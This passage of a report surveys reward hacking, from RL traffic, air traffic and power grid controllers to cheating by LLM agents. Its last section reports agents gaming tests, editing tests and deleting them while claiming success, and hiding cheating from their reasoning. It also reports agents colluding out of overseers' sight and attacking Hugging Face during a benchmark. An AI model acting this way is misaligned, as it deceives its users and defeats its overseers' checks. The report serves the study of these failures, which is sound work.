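If operators cannot observe the true reward, they might still notice that a policy behaves oddly. Pan and colleagues tested this with detectors that used one trusted policy to classify others as acceptable or problematic. In the traffic simulation, each detector ran the unknown policy five times. Every ten steps, it compared the policy's action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. Two detectors averaged the differences over the run, using different distance formulas, and a third used the range of the differences.

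The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The averaging detectors did best on the bottleneck, at 88.9%. On the merging road with average speed as the proxy, they scored 52.7% and 55.4%, while the range detector scored 71.4%. In the epidemic task, the range detector scored 88.1% and the other two 45.2% and 59.5%. Each of the three fell below 60% on at least one task, and an operator would not know in advance which one to rely on.

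A second measure, the F-1 score, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the merging road with a misweighted proxy, all three detectors scored 0.824. Seven of the ten policies in that test were problematic, so an alarm that went off for every policy would have scored the same. The tests were small, with between 10 and 23 policies each, and left out any policy that was hard to classify, though real operators would have to judge those too.

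Distance from a trusted policy is also an imperfect warning sign, because a truly better policy will behave differently too. If engineers penalised whatever the detector flags, training would select for policies that the detector misses. Pan and colleagues therefore say that such a detector would have to keep working when policies are optimised against it.

### Keeping a new policy close to a trusted one

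Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a base policy to imitate the simulator's human-like drivers. They then trained new policies to maximise average speed minus a penalty for departing from this trusted policy, so departing could still raise the score if the gain in speed exceeded the penalty.

The penalty can compare only what the policies do in each situation, or it can also compare how often they get into each situation. Small differences in action can add up. In the insulin task, one policy was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin, so the two looked close at each decision, but it left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

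Laidlaw and colleagues therefore favour a penalty based on how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. For each combination of situation and action, they divide the new policy's frequency by the base policy's. They then average this ratio over everything the new policy does and subtract 1. The result is called the chi-squared divergence, and it is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the new policy spends a tenth of its time on something the base policy does a thousandth of the time, the ratio is 100, which alone adds about 10 to the total. A policy that parks a car on a ramp would receive a very large penalty.

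They also proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, G the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and D the divergence. The gain in true reward is then at least (G − √((1 − r²)D))/r, with both gains in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and G and D are both 1, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation. If D is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound does not apply if the new policy does things the base policy never does. Engineers also need to estimate r, which is difficult if they cannot measure the true reward.

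The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs on the merging road. The reward is always negative because it penalises commute time, so figures closer to zero are better.

| How the policy was obtained | True reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating human drivers (base policy) | −2.28 |
| Maximising average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed with a penalty on actions alone | −1.29 |
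| Average speed with a penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Maximising the true reward directly | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty gave a result about 25 times worse than imitating human drivers. The last row is a control: the same learning method did well on the same road when given the true reward, so the proxy caused the failure. With the best penalty, training on the flawed proxy still achieved more than 80% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward achieved. The penalty on actions alone did nearly as well here, but it did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the insulin and epidemic tasks.

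These results are for the best penalty strength, and the wrong strength can undo the benefit. At half that strength, the median was still −1.35, but the results varied so widely that at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter, the median was −54.35. At five times the best strength, it was −1.85, which is still better than the base policy. When the best strength is uncertain, a penalty that is too strong is therefore safer than one that is too weak, although the improvement is smaller.

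Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That makes sense in a test of remedies, but −57.38 is therefore not an estimate of how badly a typical project would go.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that earlier researchers picked the best penalty by looking at the true reward, which real designers cannot do. Its method assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy. Many rewards fit that description, and the program trains to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In situations the base policy never enters, the worst plausible reward can be arbitrarily bad, so training discourages the program from entering them.

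On the merging road, the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.3. Their policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since only the new method trains for the worst case. In a broader and more informative test, the researchers drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several levels of correlation, and their policies earned more on average, with less variation. The researchers still had no principled way to choose which correlation to assume.

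They also found a practical fault in the earlier method. It uses a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network was originally not trained for long enough. As a result, policies still entered some situations that the base policy never visited, despite the penalty. Training the second network for longer made this much rarer. A theoretical guarantee can therefore fail in practice when one of its inputs is poorly estimated.

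Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known factors, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Designers can then use the weights of the worst-case reward to see where their proxy is most open to exploitation. But this version lost some of its advantage when the list omitted a factor in the true reward, such as commute time in the traffic task. It is better suited to proxies that give factors the wrong weights than to proxies based on the wrong concept.

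### Repairing the reward with feedback

All these penalties leave the flawed reward in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to the designers' formula. Each round trains a policy on the current reward. A judge then compares the policy's runs with those of a reference policy and says which run in each pair is better. The program fits a correction to these answers and starts the next round. The method discourages changes to the reward for pairs that the original formula already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, since hacking usually involves rewarding something too much.

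In the traffic task, the researchers took 19 runs from each policy and compared every pair, for 361 comparisons a round. They tested the repair method against several others, including one that learned the whole reward from comparisons and one that used a penalty like that of Laidlaw and colleagues. The repair method did significantly better than every other method in at least one round of the insulin task, the epidemic task and a small grid world, but in traffic it only matched the method that learned the whole reward. The researchers also tested a traffic proxy with the opposite kind of error, which left out the reward for speed, and one round of comparisons repaired it.

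A repaired reward is still a proxy, so the researchers checked whether it would still work under more optimisation. In the traffic simulation, new policies trained on it from different random starting points performed close to the best possible, even with longer training. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Engineers who retrain a controller for longer, or with a larger network, would need to test the reward again.

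The judge in these experiments was a formula that used the true reward but made occasional random errors. When the researchers doubled the noise in the grid world, the judge's accuracy on a pair it had ranked correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%, and the method did worse. If a traffic engineer replaced the formula and took two minutes to compare two complete runs, one round would take 12 hours. Traffic is probably one of the easier tests of whether feedback can repair a reward, because a car blocking a ramp is obvious to anyone who watches.

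## Trained controllers for air traffic and power grids in simulation

Pan and colleagues deliberately put errors in their rewards. Researchers who train controllers for aircraft and power grids try to avoid such errors, so the rewards they write better show the mistakes designers make by accident. The evidence so far comes from simulators, and most of these researchers were measuring performance, not looking for reward hacking.

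### How a program learns to separate aircraft

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a program to guide two aircraft through an invented sector with crossing routes. The simulator updates every six seconds, as UK radar does, and each run lasts 30 minutes. At each update the program receives ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn it needs to head for the next point on its route, the turn for the point after that, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The program can then turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Both aircraft stay at 30,000 feet, and the program cannot change their speed.

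*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that has more freedom but controls only one aircraft. Every 30 seconds it can turn the aircraft 5 degrees, change its speed by 50 knots, move it up or down one level, or combine these, for 27 possible actions. It observes only the three nearest of several dozen other aircraft, all of which fly straight along fixed routes and never react.

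The commands a program can give also determine which loopholes it can exploit. A program that controls only headings cannot keep aircraft apart by leaving one at an inefficient altitude, but one that also controls altitude can, so its reward needs a term to discourage this.

### One reward, term by term

Carvell and colleagues published their whole reward function, with its weights. At every update the program can lose points in three ways.

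The first penalty grows as an aircraft strays from the centre of its route. At x nautical miles from the centre line, the aircraft scores e^(−(x/6)²) − 1, which is 0 on the line, −0.50 at 5 miles and −0.94 at 10 miles, the edge of the route.

The second penalty discourages frequent instructions. It is 0.3 × (n/10 − 1), where n is the number of updates since the last instruction, and it disappears after ten updates (one minute).

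The third penalty is for danger. It equals −2 × (1 − d/150) × e^(−(s/5)²), where d is the distance between the aircraft now, in miles, and s is the smallest distance they are predicted to reach on their current course.

At the end of a run, the program earns 5 points each for bringing the aircraft to the exit at the correct level, keeping them inside the sector, and giving each aircraft fewer than 30 instructions. It earns another 20 points for doing all three, for a full bonus of 35.

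The danger term avoids a fault that Carvell and colleagues criticise in an earlier reward, which penalised only actual losses of separation. Under that kind of reward, a program can point two aircraft at each other without penalty as long as it turns them away in time. Human controllers keep aircraft on courses that would stay safe without further instructions. Because the newer term uses the predicted distance, it penalises a dangerous course well before the aircraft get close.

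However, the formula does not treat the 5-mile minimum as a threshold. As the predicted distance shrinks from 5.1 miles, which is legal, to 4.9 miles, which is a loss of separation, the penalty grows by only about 8%. None of the three conditions for the bonus requires the aircraft to stay separated, so a run in which they come too close can still earn all 35 points.

The weights also determine the tradeoff between safety and staying on route. Suppose the aircraft are 50 miles apart and will pass 5 miles from each other. The danger penalty is then 0.49 per update. Widening the gap to 10 miles would remove nearly all of that penalty, but if one aircraft has to move 5 miles off its route, the route penalty is 0.50. On these two terms alone, widening the gap slightly increases the total penalty. When the aircraft are 30 miles apart, the danger penalty is 0.59, so widening the gap reduces the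 total.

The instruction penalty depends on the time since the last instruction, not on the number of instructions. Seven turns spaced a minute apart incur a total penalty of about 11.6 points, while seven in a row incur about 3.5. A program therefore scores best by giving its instructions in bursts. Carvell and colleagues wanted this because they had written software that merges each burst into a single command, so seven consecutive instructions to turn right 10 degrees become one to turn right 70 degrees. Without that software, the same reward would encourage the program to call a pilot seven times in under a minute.

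The reward has no term for delay or fuel. This does little harm while the program cannot change speed and loses points for leaving the route. But if engineers later let it slow aircraft down, it could keep two aircraft apart by slowing one of them by any amount without losing points. The added control would expose a gap that was already in the reward, much as finer control of acceleration made Pan and colleagues' traffic policies worse.

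The simulation also omits traffic outside the sector. The route penalty never exceeds 1, so an aircraft 60 miles off course receives almost the same penalty per update as one 15 miles off. Only the lost bonus discourages the program from solving a difficult conflict by sending an aircraft into airspace that another controller would be using in reality. Carvell and colleagues do not report that their program did this.

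*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) describes a program that issues speed advisories and whose reward switches between three formulas. When no conflict is predicted within a fixed time, the program earns points for bringing aircraft close to their desired speeds. When a conflict is predicted, penalties replace those points, and a near-collision brings a large penalty. This prevents the program from trading safety for speed during a predicted conflict, but it can still earn speed points when a conflict lies just beyond the prediction limit.

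### What the success rates count

Li and colleagues tested five learning algorithms in simulated airspace 400 kilometres across, with 1,000 runs at each of three traffic levels. Their own algorithm, Diffusion-AC, is designed to keep several avoidance manoeuvres available instead of settling on one. The table compares it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that Carvell and colleagues also chose. A loss of separation here means coming within 10 kilometres of another aircraft at the same altitude, and a near-collision means coming within 200 metres.

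| Other aircraft | Algorithm | Reached destination | Lost separation | Near-collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Diffusion-AC | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | PPO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 36 | Diffusion-AC | 96.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 36 | PPO | 96.0% | 8.0% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 48 | Diffusion-AC | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 48 | PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |

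Li and colleagues count a run as a success if the aircraft reaches its destination without a near-collision, even if it lost separation on the way. A 100% success rate can therefore include losses of separation. The success rate also hides a large difference in safety. In the densest traffic, the rates for PPO and Diffusion-AC are less than one percentage point apart, but PPO had over five times as many near-collisions. Diffusion-AC's failures were mostly flights that ran out of time, which is much less serious.

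At Diffusion-AC's rates in the densest traffic, about 280 of every 10,000 flights would have a loss of separation and about 120 would have a near-collision. These rates are per flight, and one flight may involve several conflicts or none. Even a success rate of 99.97% would mean three failures in every 10,000 flights, far more than regulators would accept if those failures were collisions.

In Carvell and colleagues' test, the aircraft lost separation in one of 100 runs, or 100 per 10,000. With only one failure observed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 545 per 10,000. Under a second program, which had similar training but could directly order turns of up to 90 degrees, the aircraft lost separation in nine of 100 runs. Some of the random routes may never have brought the aircraft into conflict, so the failure rate per conflict could be higher.

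### Strategies the designers did not want

The clearest unwanted behaviour in these studies is issuing too many instructions. When Carvell and colleagues trained a program without the instruction penalty, it gave an average of 113 instructions per run and kept alternating between left and right turns to hold the aircraft on the centre line. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5, and merging bursts of instructions reduced it to 7.2. The first program's behaviour fits the definition of reward hacking because it did well on what the reward measured but would have been useless to a pilot. It is a mild case, though, and the researchers trained that program to show why the penalty was needed.

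The penalty worked less well once the program also had to keep the aircraft apart, even though the researchers had raised its weight slightly. Even after merging, the program averaged 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds. That is about 40 per aircraft, well over the limit of 30 in the program's bonus.

Li and colleagues' reward raises a more serious possibility. They describe it in two slightly inconsistent ways, but both give 1 point for reaching the destination and subtract 1 point for a near-collision, which also ends the run. The mathematical version adds a penalty at every step for distance from the destination. Their reported average scores, around −96 per run for progress towards the destination, make sense only if this penalty was used.

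In the lightest traffic, where every flight arrived, the distance penalty averaged nearly 0.4 points per step. A near-collision therefore lowered the score by no more than about 80 seconds of ordinary flying did. It also ended the run, which cancelled all later distance penalties. In theory, a program could raise its score by causing a near-collision early in the flight.

Most of the trained programs did not do this, since four of the five algorithms reached the destination in over 90% of runs. Hitting a target 400 metres wide with 5-degree turns would also be difficult. In the densest traffic, however, PPO lost separation in 10.7% of runs and had a near-collision in 6.4%, so about 60% of the flights that came within 10 kilometres of another aircraft went on to come within 200 metres. That share is oddly high, since it would be about 2% if the closest distances were spread evenly.

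One possible reason is that the program had little to gain from escaping. In the formula, it loses half a point for each step spent too close to another aircraft, so three such steps lose it more than a near-collision does. Li and colleagues suggest instead that PPO learns a single avoidance manoeuvre and has no alternative when that fails. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Retraining the programs with a near-collision penalty of several hundred points would help, because the share should fall sharply if the first explanation is correct.

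The reward was also a poor guide to which program was safer. PPO had a slightly higher reward than Diffusion-AC during training, so an engineer choosing by training reward would have picked the program with more near-collisions. In the final tests in dense traffic, Diffusion-AC had the higher reward, but only by about 2%. A fifth algorithm, TD3, ran out of time in about nine runs out of ten and had by far the lowest reward. This was a failure to learn, not reward hacking, and an engineer would have noticed it from the reward.

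The near-collision counts may be too low. An aircraft in this simulator flies nearly 7 kilometres between updates. If the program checks distances only at the updates, two aircraft could pass within 200 metres of each other without the program recording it.

### Project Bluebird

Carvell and colleagues' work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project's core goal is to provide a place to train and test AI controllers. The project has built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace between airports that also includes the invented airspaces NATS uses to train its staff. The twin is probabilistic, so it can represent uncertainty about how an aircraft will fly.

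Bluebird deals with imperfect rewards by having people assess the programs. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the project adapted the assessment that NATS gives to trainee controllers on its basic course. The paper argues that automated tests are not enough, because good controlling practice is too difficult to translate into numbers. It contrasts air traffic control with self-driving cars, which developers have tested extensively by generating large numbers of scenarios.

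A human assessor can object to too many instructions or an odd route even if the reward has no penalty for them, which makes the assessment a useful second measure. But assessors can watch only a few runs, so they are unlikely to see rare failures. Also, a course designed for people tests for the mistakes that people tend to make. A trainee who passes can probably handle similar traffic outside the test, but a program that passes may have learned something much narrower.

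*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that Bluebird's current programs are close to human proficiency in routine scenarios, but calls certified use in real operations a significant long-term challenge. The project also plans to run the twin on live traffic data, which would let researchers compare a program's decisions with those of controllers handling the same aircraft.

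### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Studies of power grids are easier to compare because most use the same simulator, Grid2Op. The French grid operator RTE released it as open-source software and in 2019 began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reviews the competitions and the methods people have tried.

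The simulator moves in five-minute steps through prepared scenarios of supply and demand. The program, usually called an agent, mainly changes how the grid is connected. It can switch a line on or off, or split a substation, the site where lines, generators and customers meet. Equipment there can connect to either of two metal bars, and moving some of it to the second bar changes the paths power takes. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying generators to change their output is expensive. But the number of useful ways to split one substation grows quickly, from fewer than 200 in a grid of 14 substations to 66,810 in a grid of 36.

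If a line carries too much current for more than three steps (the default limit), the simulator disconnects it and its power moves to other lines. An episode ends when the scenario is complete or when the agent fails, for instance by cutting off a customer or a generator. The simulator controls voltage and matches supply to demand, so agents never learn to do either.

van der Sar and colleagues point out that these rules do not require the grid to withstand the loss of any one element, the N-1 criterion that real operators follow. An agent can leave the grid one fault away from collapse and lose nothing unless the fault occurs. From 2020, some competitions added an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, which makes such fragile arrangements costly, though only for the lines it attacks.

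The 2021 competition also rewarded agents for asking for help. An agent earned points for raising an alarm early enough before a failure, and more if it identified the right part of the grid. An agent could have exploited this by raising the alarm constantly, so the organisers limited the number of alarms each could raise.

### What the grid rewards leave out

van der Sar and colleagues collected the rewards that different teams had used. One of the most common scores each line by its spare capacity and adds up the results. A line scores 1 minus the square of its load, where the load is a fraction of the line's limit. At half its limit a line scores 0.75, at 90% it scores 0.19, and at or above the limit it scores 0.

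Since the scores are added together, small gains on many lines can outweigh a dangerous overload on one. Suppose a grid has 20 lines, each at half its limit, for a total score of 15. If a change lowers 19 of them to 45% but pushes the last to 110%, the total rises to 15.15. An agent may learn from experience that overloads lead to failures, but the immediate reward is still higher with the overload. The reward is also the same whether a line is overloaded by 1% or by 50%.

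As written, the formula even gives the full point to a disconnected line, because such a line carries no current. The winners of the 2022 competition used a reward without this flaw. It adds up the loads of all overloaded lines and shrinks by about 39% for each line out of service.

Other teams scored only the most heavily loaded line, so an agent gained nothing by relieving the second worst. One team rewarded only survival, with a point for each step the grid survived. Another rewarded low energy losses and did well even though its formula did not include overloads. The winners of the 2023 competition added 4 points for every step in which the agent did nothing. Their reward for line loading could not exceed 2 points, so an action had to bring lasting benefits to be worth taking.

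None of these choices is obviously foolish, and several produced winning agents. According to the survey, designing a reward by hand to capture the desired behaviour can be extremely complicated. Some teams avoided this problem by training agents to imitate an expert program, but the expert was usually a search for the action that most reduced the worst overload, so the agent learned the same proxy.

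### Checking an agent against a second score

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) directly discusses the risk of reward hacking, which it calls "reward farming". It also warns that an agent whose reward is mostly negative may learn to crash the grid early to stop the losses. The distance penalty in Li and colleagues' air traffic reward creates the same incentive. The power grid paper presents reward hacking as a risk to design against, not as something observed.

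Their own reward is therefore never heavily negative. It compares the cost of lost energy with the cost of all the energy generated. Both use the same price, so the reward equals the share of generated power that reaches customers. If generators produce 100 megawatts and customers receive 97, the reward is 0.97. An action that breaks the simulator's rules earns 0.

To check for reward farming, the researchers also scored their agents with a formula from the L2RPN competitions. It adds the cost of lost energy at the current price and, if the grid fails, a large charge for the demand left unserved until the end of the scenario. An agent scores 0 if its total cost equals that of an agent that never acts. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline because it is often the right decision. On the researchers' small grid of five substations, it kept the grid running through three of the 20 week-long scenarios.

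The trained agents scored 100 or more on this second measure in many scenarios, including two that the researchers had kept out of training. The size of the saving is unclear, because a score of 100 means a saving of 80% in the text but 20% in a figure caption. Either way, the check showed no sign of reward farming.

How much that proves depends on how different the two measures are. Both reward low energy losses, but the second also includes prices and a penalty for blackouts, so it could expose an agent that saved energy when prices were low or let the grid fail. Neither measure counts how often the agent reconfigures the grid. Grid2Op normally allows a change to only one substation per step, because operators and equipment can make only a limited number of changes at once. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues removed that limit to give their agents more freedom. An agent that rearranged every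 substation as often as the simulator allowed could therefore have scored well on both measures and still been impossible to use.

The researchers' third measure was how much training each agent needed before it could reliably complete every scenario. Agents that trained against an opponent earned less reward during training, as expected for a harder task, but became reliable much sooner. With the best way of representing the grid, they typically needed about 100,000 steps, compared with about 1.5 million without an opponent. Someone comparing only the training rewards would have preferred the less reliable agents.

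### How grid agents fail

Good results on a small grid have not carried over to large ones. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested agents on three grids, with five week-long episodes for each. Its method uses a learned model to predict which actions would reduce the worst overload, and the agent chooses among those. The agent lasted the full week every time on the grid with 14 substations, and just over six days on average on the one with 36. The table shows the results on the largest grid, which has 118 substations and an opponent that can disconnect up to three lines at once.

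| Agent | Average survival | Total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 hour | 1,038 | 79 |
| PPO | 9 hours | 23,831 | 210 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy's method | 36 hours | 84,644 | 194 |
| Adapted 2023 competition winner | 60 hours | 137,421 | 192 |

Total reward ranks the agents in the same order as survival, mostly because an agent that lasts longer collects more. Reward per step ranks PPO first, even though its grid failed within half a day. The later hours may have been harder, which would lower the average for agents that survived longer, and five episodes are too few for firm conclusions. Still, a team that chose an agent by average reward per step would have picked the wrong one.

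Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) looked at failures in more detail in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*. They ran three agents through 1,662 scenarios on a grid of 118 substations, ten times each. The agent that did nothing failed in 99% of runs, and the two trained agents failed in about 70%. Doing nothing is therefore a very weak baseline on a large grid, since an agent can beat it by a wide margin and still fail in most runs.

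The researchers sorted the 39,635 failures into five groups according to the state of the grid five minutes before each run ended. Disconnected lines accounted for 56% of the passive agent's failures, but only 12% of the trained agents' failures. Around 60% of the trained agents' failures fell into a group where the agent had changed the connections at many substations.

The agents' own changes did not necessarily cause these failures, because runs in this group also lasted longest, which gave the agents more time to make changes. Line loading gave relatively little warning of these failures, which were the most common type for trained agents. The most heavily loaded line in this group was on average only 3% over its limit just before the grid failed, compared with 43% in the group with disconnected lines. Many of the rewards in the survey depend on line loading, and the better of these two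 agents acts mainly when loading passes a threshold.

In 4,057 cases, a tenth of all the failures, the opponent disconnected a particular line, which left too little capacity to supply the customers beyond it, and the grid collapsed within 15 minutes whatever the agent did. Anyone who looked only at survival times would have blamed the agents, but Lehna and colleagues describe this as a design error in the environment.

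### How far the simulator results carry over

The success rates are weak evidence of how these controllers would perform in real operations. Carvell and colleagues tested two aircraft of the same type at one altitude, and in Li and colleagues' simulation the other aircraft never turn. Grid agents do not have to control voltage or meet the N-1 criterion. Performance also fell sharply when the simulations included more aircraft or more substations, and real systems are even more demanding.

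The gaps in the reward formulas are more likely to carry over to real equipment. A formula that ignores delay, or gives the maximum score to a disconnected power line, will still do so there. Whether a program exploits the gap depends on what it can do, and engineers usually give a program more control as it improves.

None of these studies reports a clear case of reward hacking in either field, apart from the flood of instructions, which the researchers expected. This is only weak evidence that reward hacking is rare. Lehna and colleagues note that most grid researchers publish only a score, sometimes with survival times, and often do not show where their agents fall short. Designers also tend to correct a reward that produces strange behaviour before they publish. Carvell and colleagues, for example, tried a range of weights and checked the results against the three conditions for the final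 bonus. That check would have caught a reward that produced too many instructions, but it could have missed one that let aircraft pass too close together.

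## Cheating by AI agents and its bearing on infrastructure

The controllers that researchers train for air traffic and power grids can take only the actions their designers listed, such as turning an aircraft by 10 degrees or switching off a line. AI agents built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can do much more. They carry out instructions in ordinary language by writing code, running commands and operating other software. Most also produce a chain of thought, a written record of their reasoning. An agent may write there that a shortcut breaks the rules and still take it, whereas the program that played CoastRunners had no information about what a race is for.

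An infrastructure operator will typically buy such an agent already trained. The AI company has used reinforcement learning on many other tasks, often with automatic tests as the reward, so the operator cannot fix that reward as researchers did in the traffic experiments. The agent can exploit whatever measure the operator uses to judge that a job is finished, such as passing tests or an empty list of alarms.

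*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the scope of a task, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. It is broader than reward hacking because it also covers an agent that breaks a rule but does the job properly.

### How often agents cheat

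In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

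| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences among the best models may be partly chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent doing 1,000 similar jobs a month would cheat in about eight of them, though many real jobs probably offer less opportunity to cheat than scenarios written to test for it.

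AISI looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where agents must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models did not try more often. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited flawed traffic rewards more, but they kept everything else the same. Commercial models also differ in how their developers trained them, and AISI thinks this has a large effect on how much they cheat.

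The figures are lower for ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

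Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. For four models, however, a warning increased cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching for answers online towards probing the test systems, which would be more dangerous on an operator's network. Cheating also inflated the results. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

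### When agents recognise the problem

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can identify a shortcut and still take it. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. In each task, one test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that a task counted as accepted only when every test passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote a special exception to pass the faulty one.

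Five models each attempted every task six times under different conditions. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three recognised the contradiction while reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut in a separate questionnaire about dilemmas at work, so a model's answers about what it would do were a poor guide to what it did. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect.

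The instructions partly caused the cheating because they set two incompatible conditions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, the agents did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts, which included two more models. The added sentence probably worked better than Kouremetis's warnings because it gave the agents an honest way to finish, whereas an agent that cannot solve a cybersecurity task has no honest way to pass it. For an operator, the failure to disclose is more worrying than the choice itself, since an engineer who knew of the contradiction could correct the test in minutes.

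Reading a model's chain of thought does not always reveal cheating. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there and, when asked afterwards, described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Penalising models for disclosing their cheating may make this worse. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which such penalties led models to conceal it. Fewer admissions after this training would therefore not show that a company's agents were cheating less.

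### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

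The trouble began largely with tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents could pass them only by deceiving the automatic scorer, and hundreds of agents cooperated on ways to do so. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. METR concluded that the attack grew out of these efforts and seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

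It was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the answers would have passed. An operator therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour only from how its work is actually scored, because the agent acts on how it expects to be scored.

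In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified passages, always on a small scale. An operator would need records of an agent's actions that the agent cannot alter, just as aircraft carry recorders that the crew cannot rewrite. The investigation was limited by the length of the transcripts, which led the researchers to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The incident also involved a highly persistent internal model and a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often anything similar would happen in routine office work.

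### How cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can affect how an agent behaves on others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that undetected reward hacking in training can lead to broader misconduct. Faisal reports that Anthropic published a similar finding in August 2026. Whether an agent has cheated on programming tests may therefore matter to an operator who uses it only for other tasks.

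Experiments by Meek and colleagues provide similar evidence. They found a pattern in one model's internal activity that distinguished cheating on programming tasks from declining to cheat. Suppressing it also reduced cheating on other tasks, which suggests that the two kinds of cheating have something in common inside the model.

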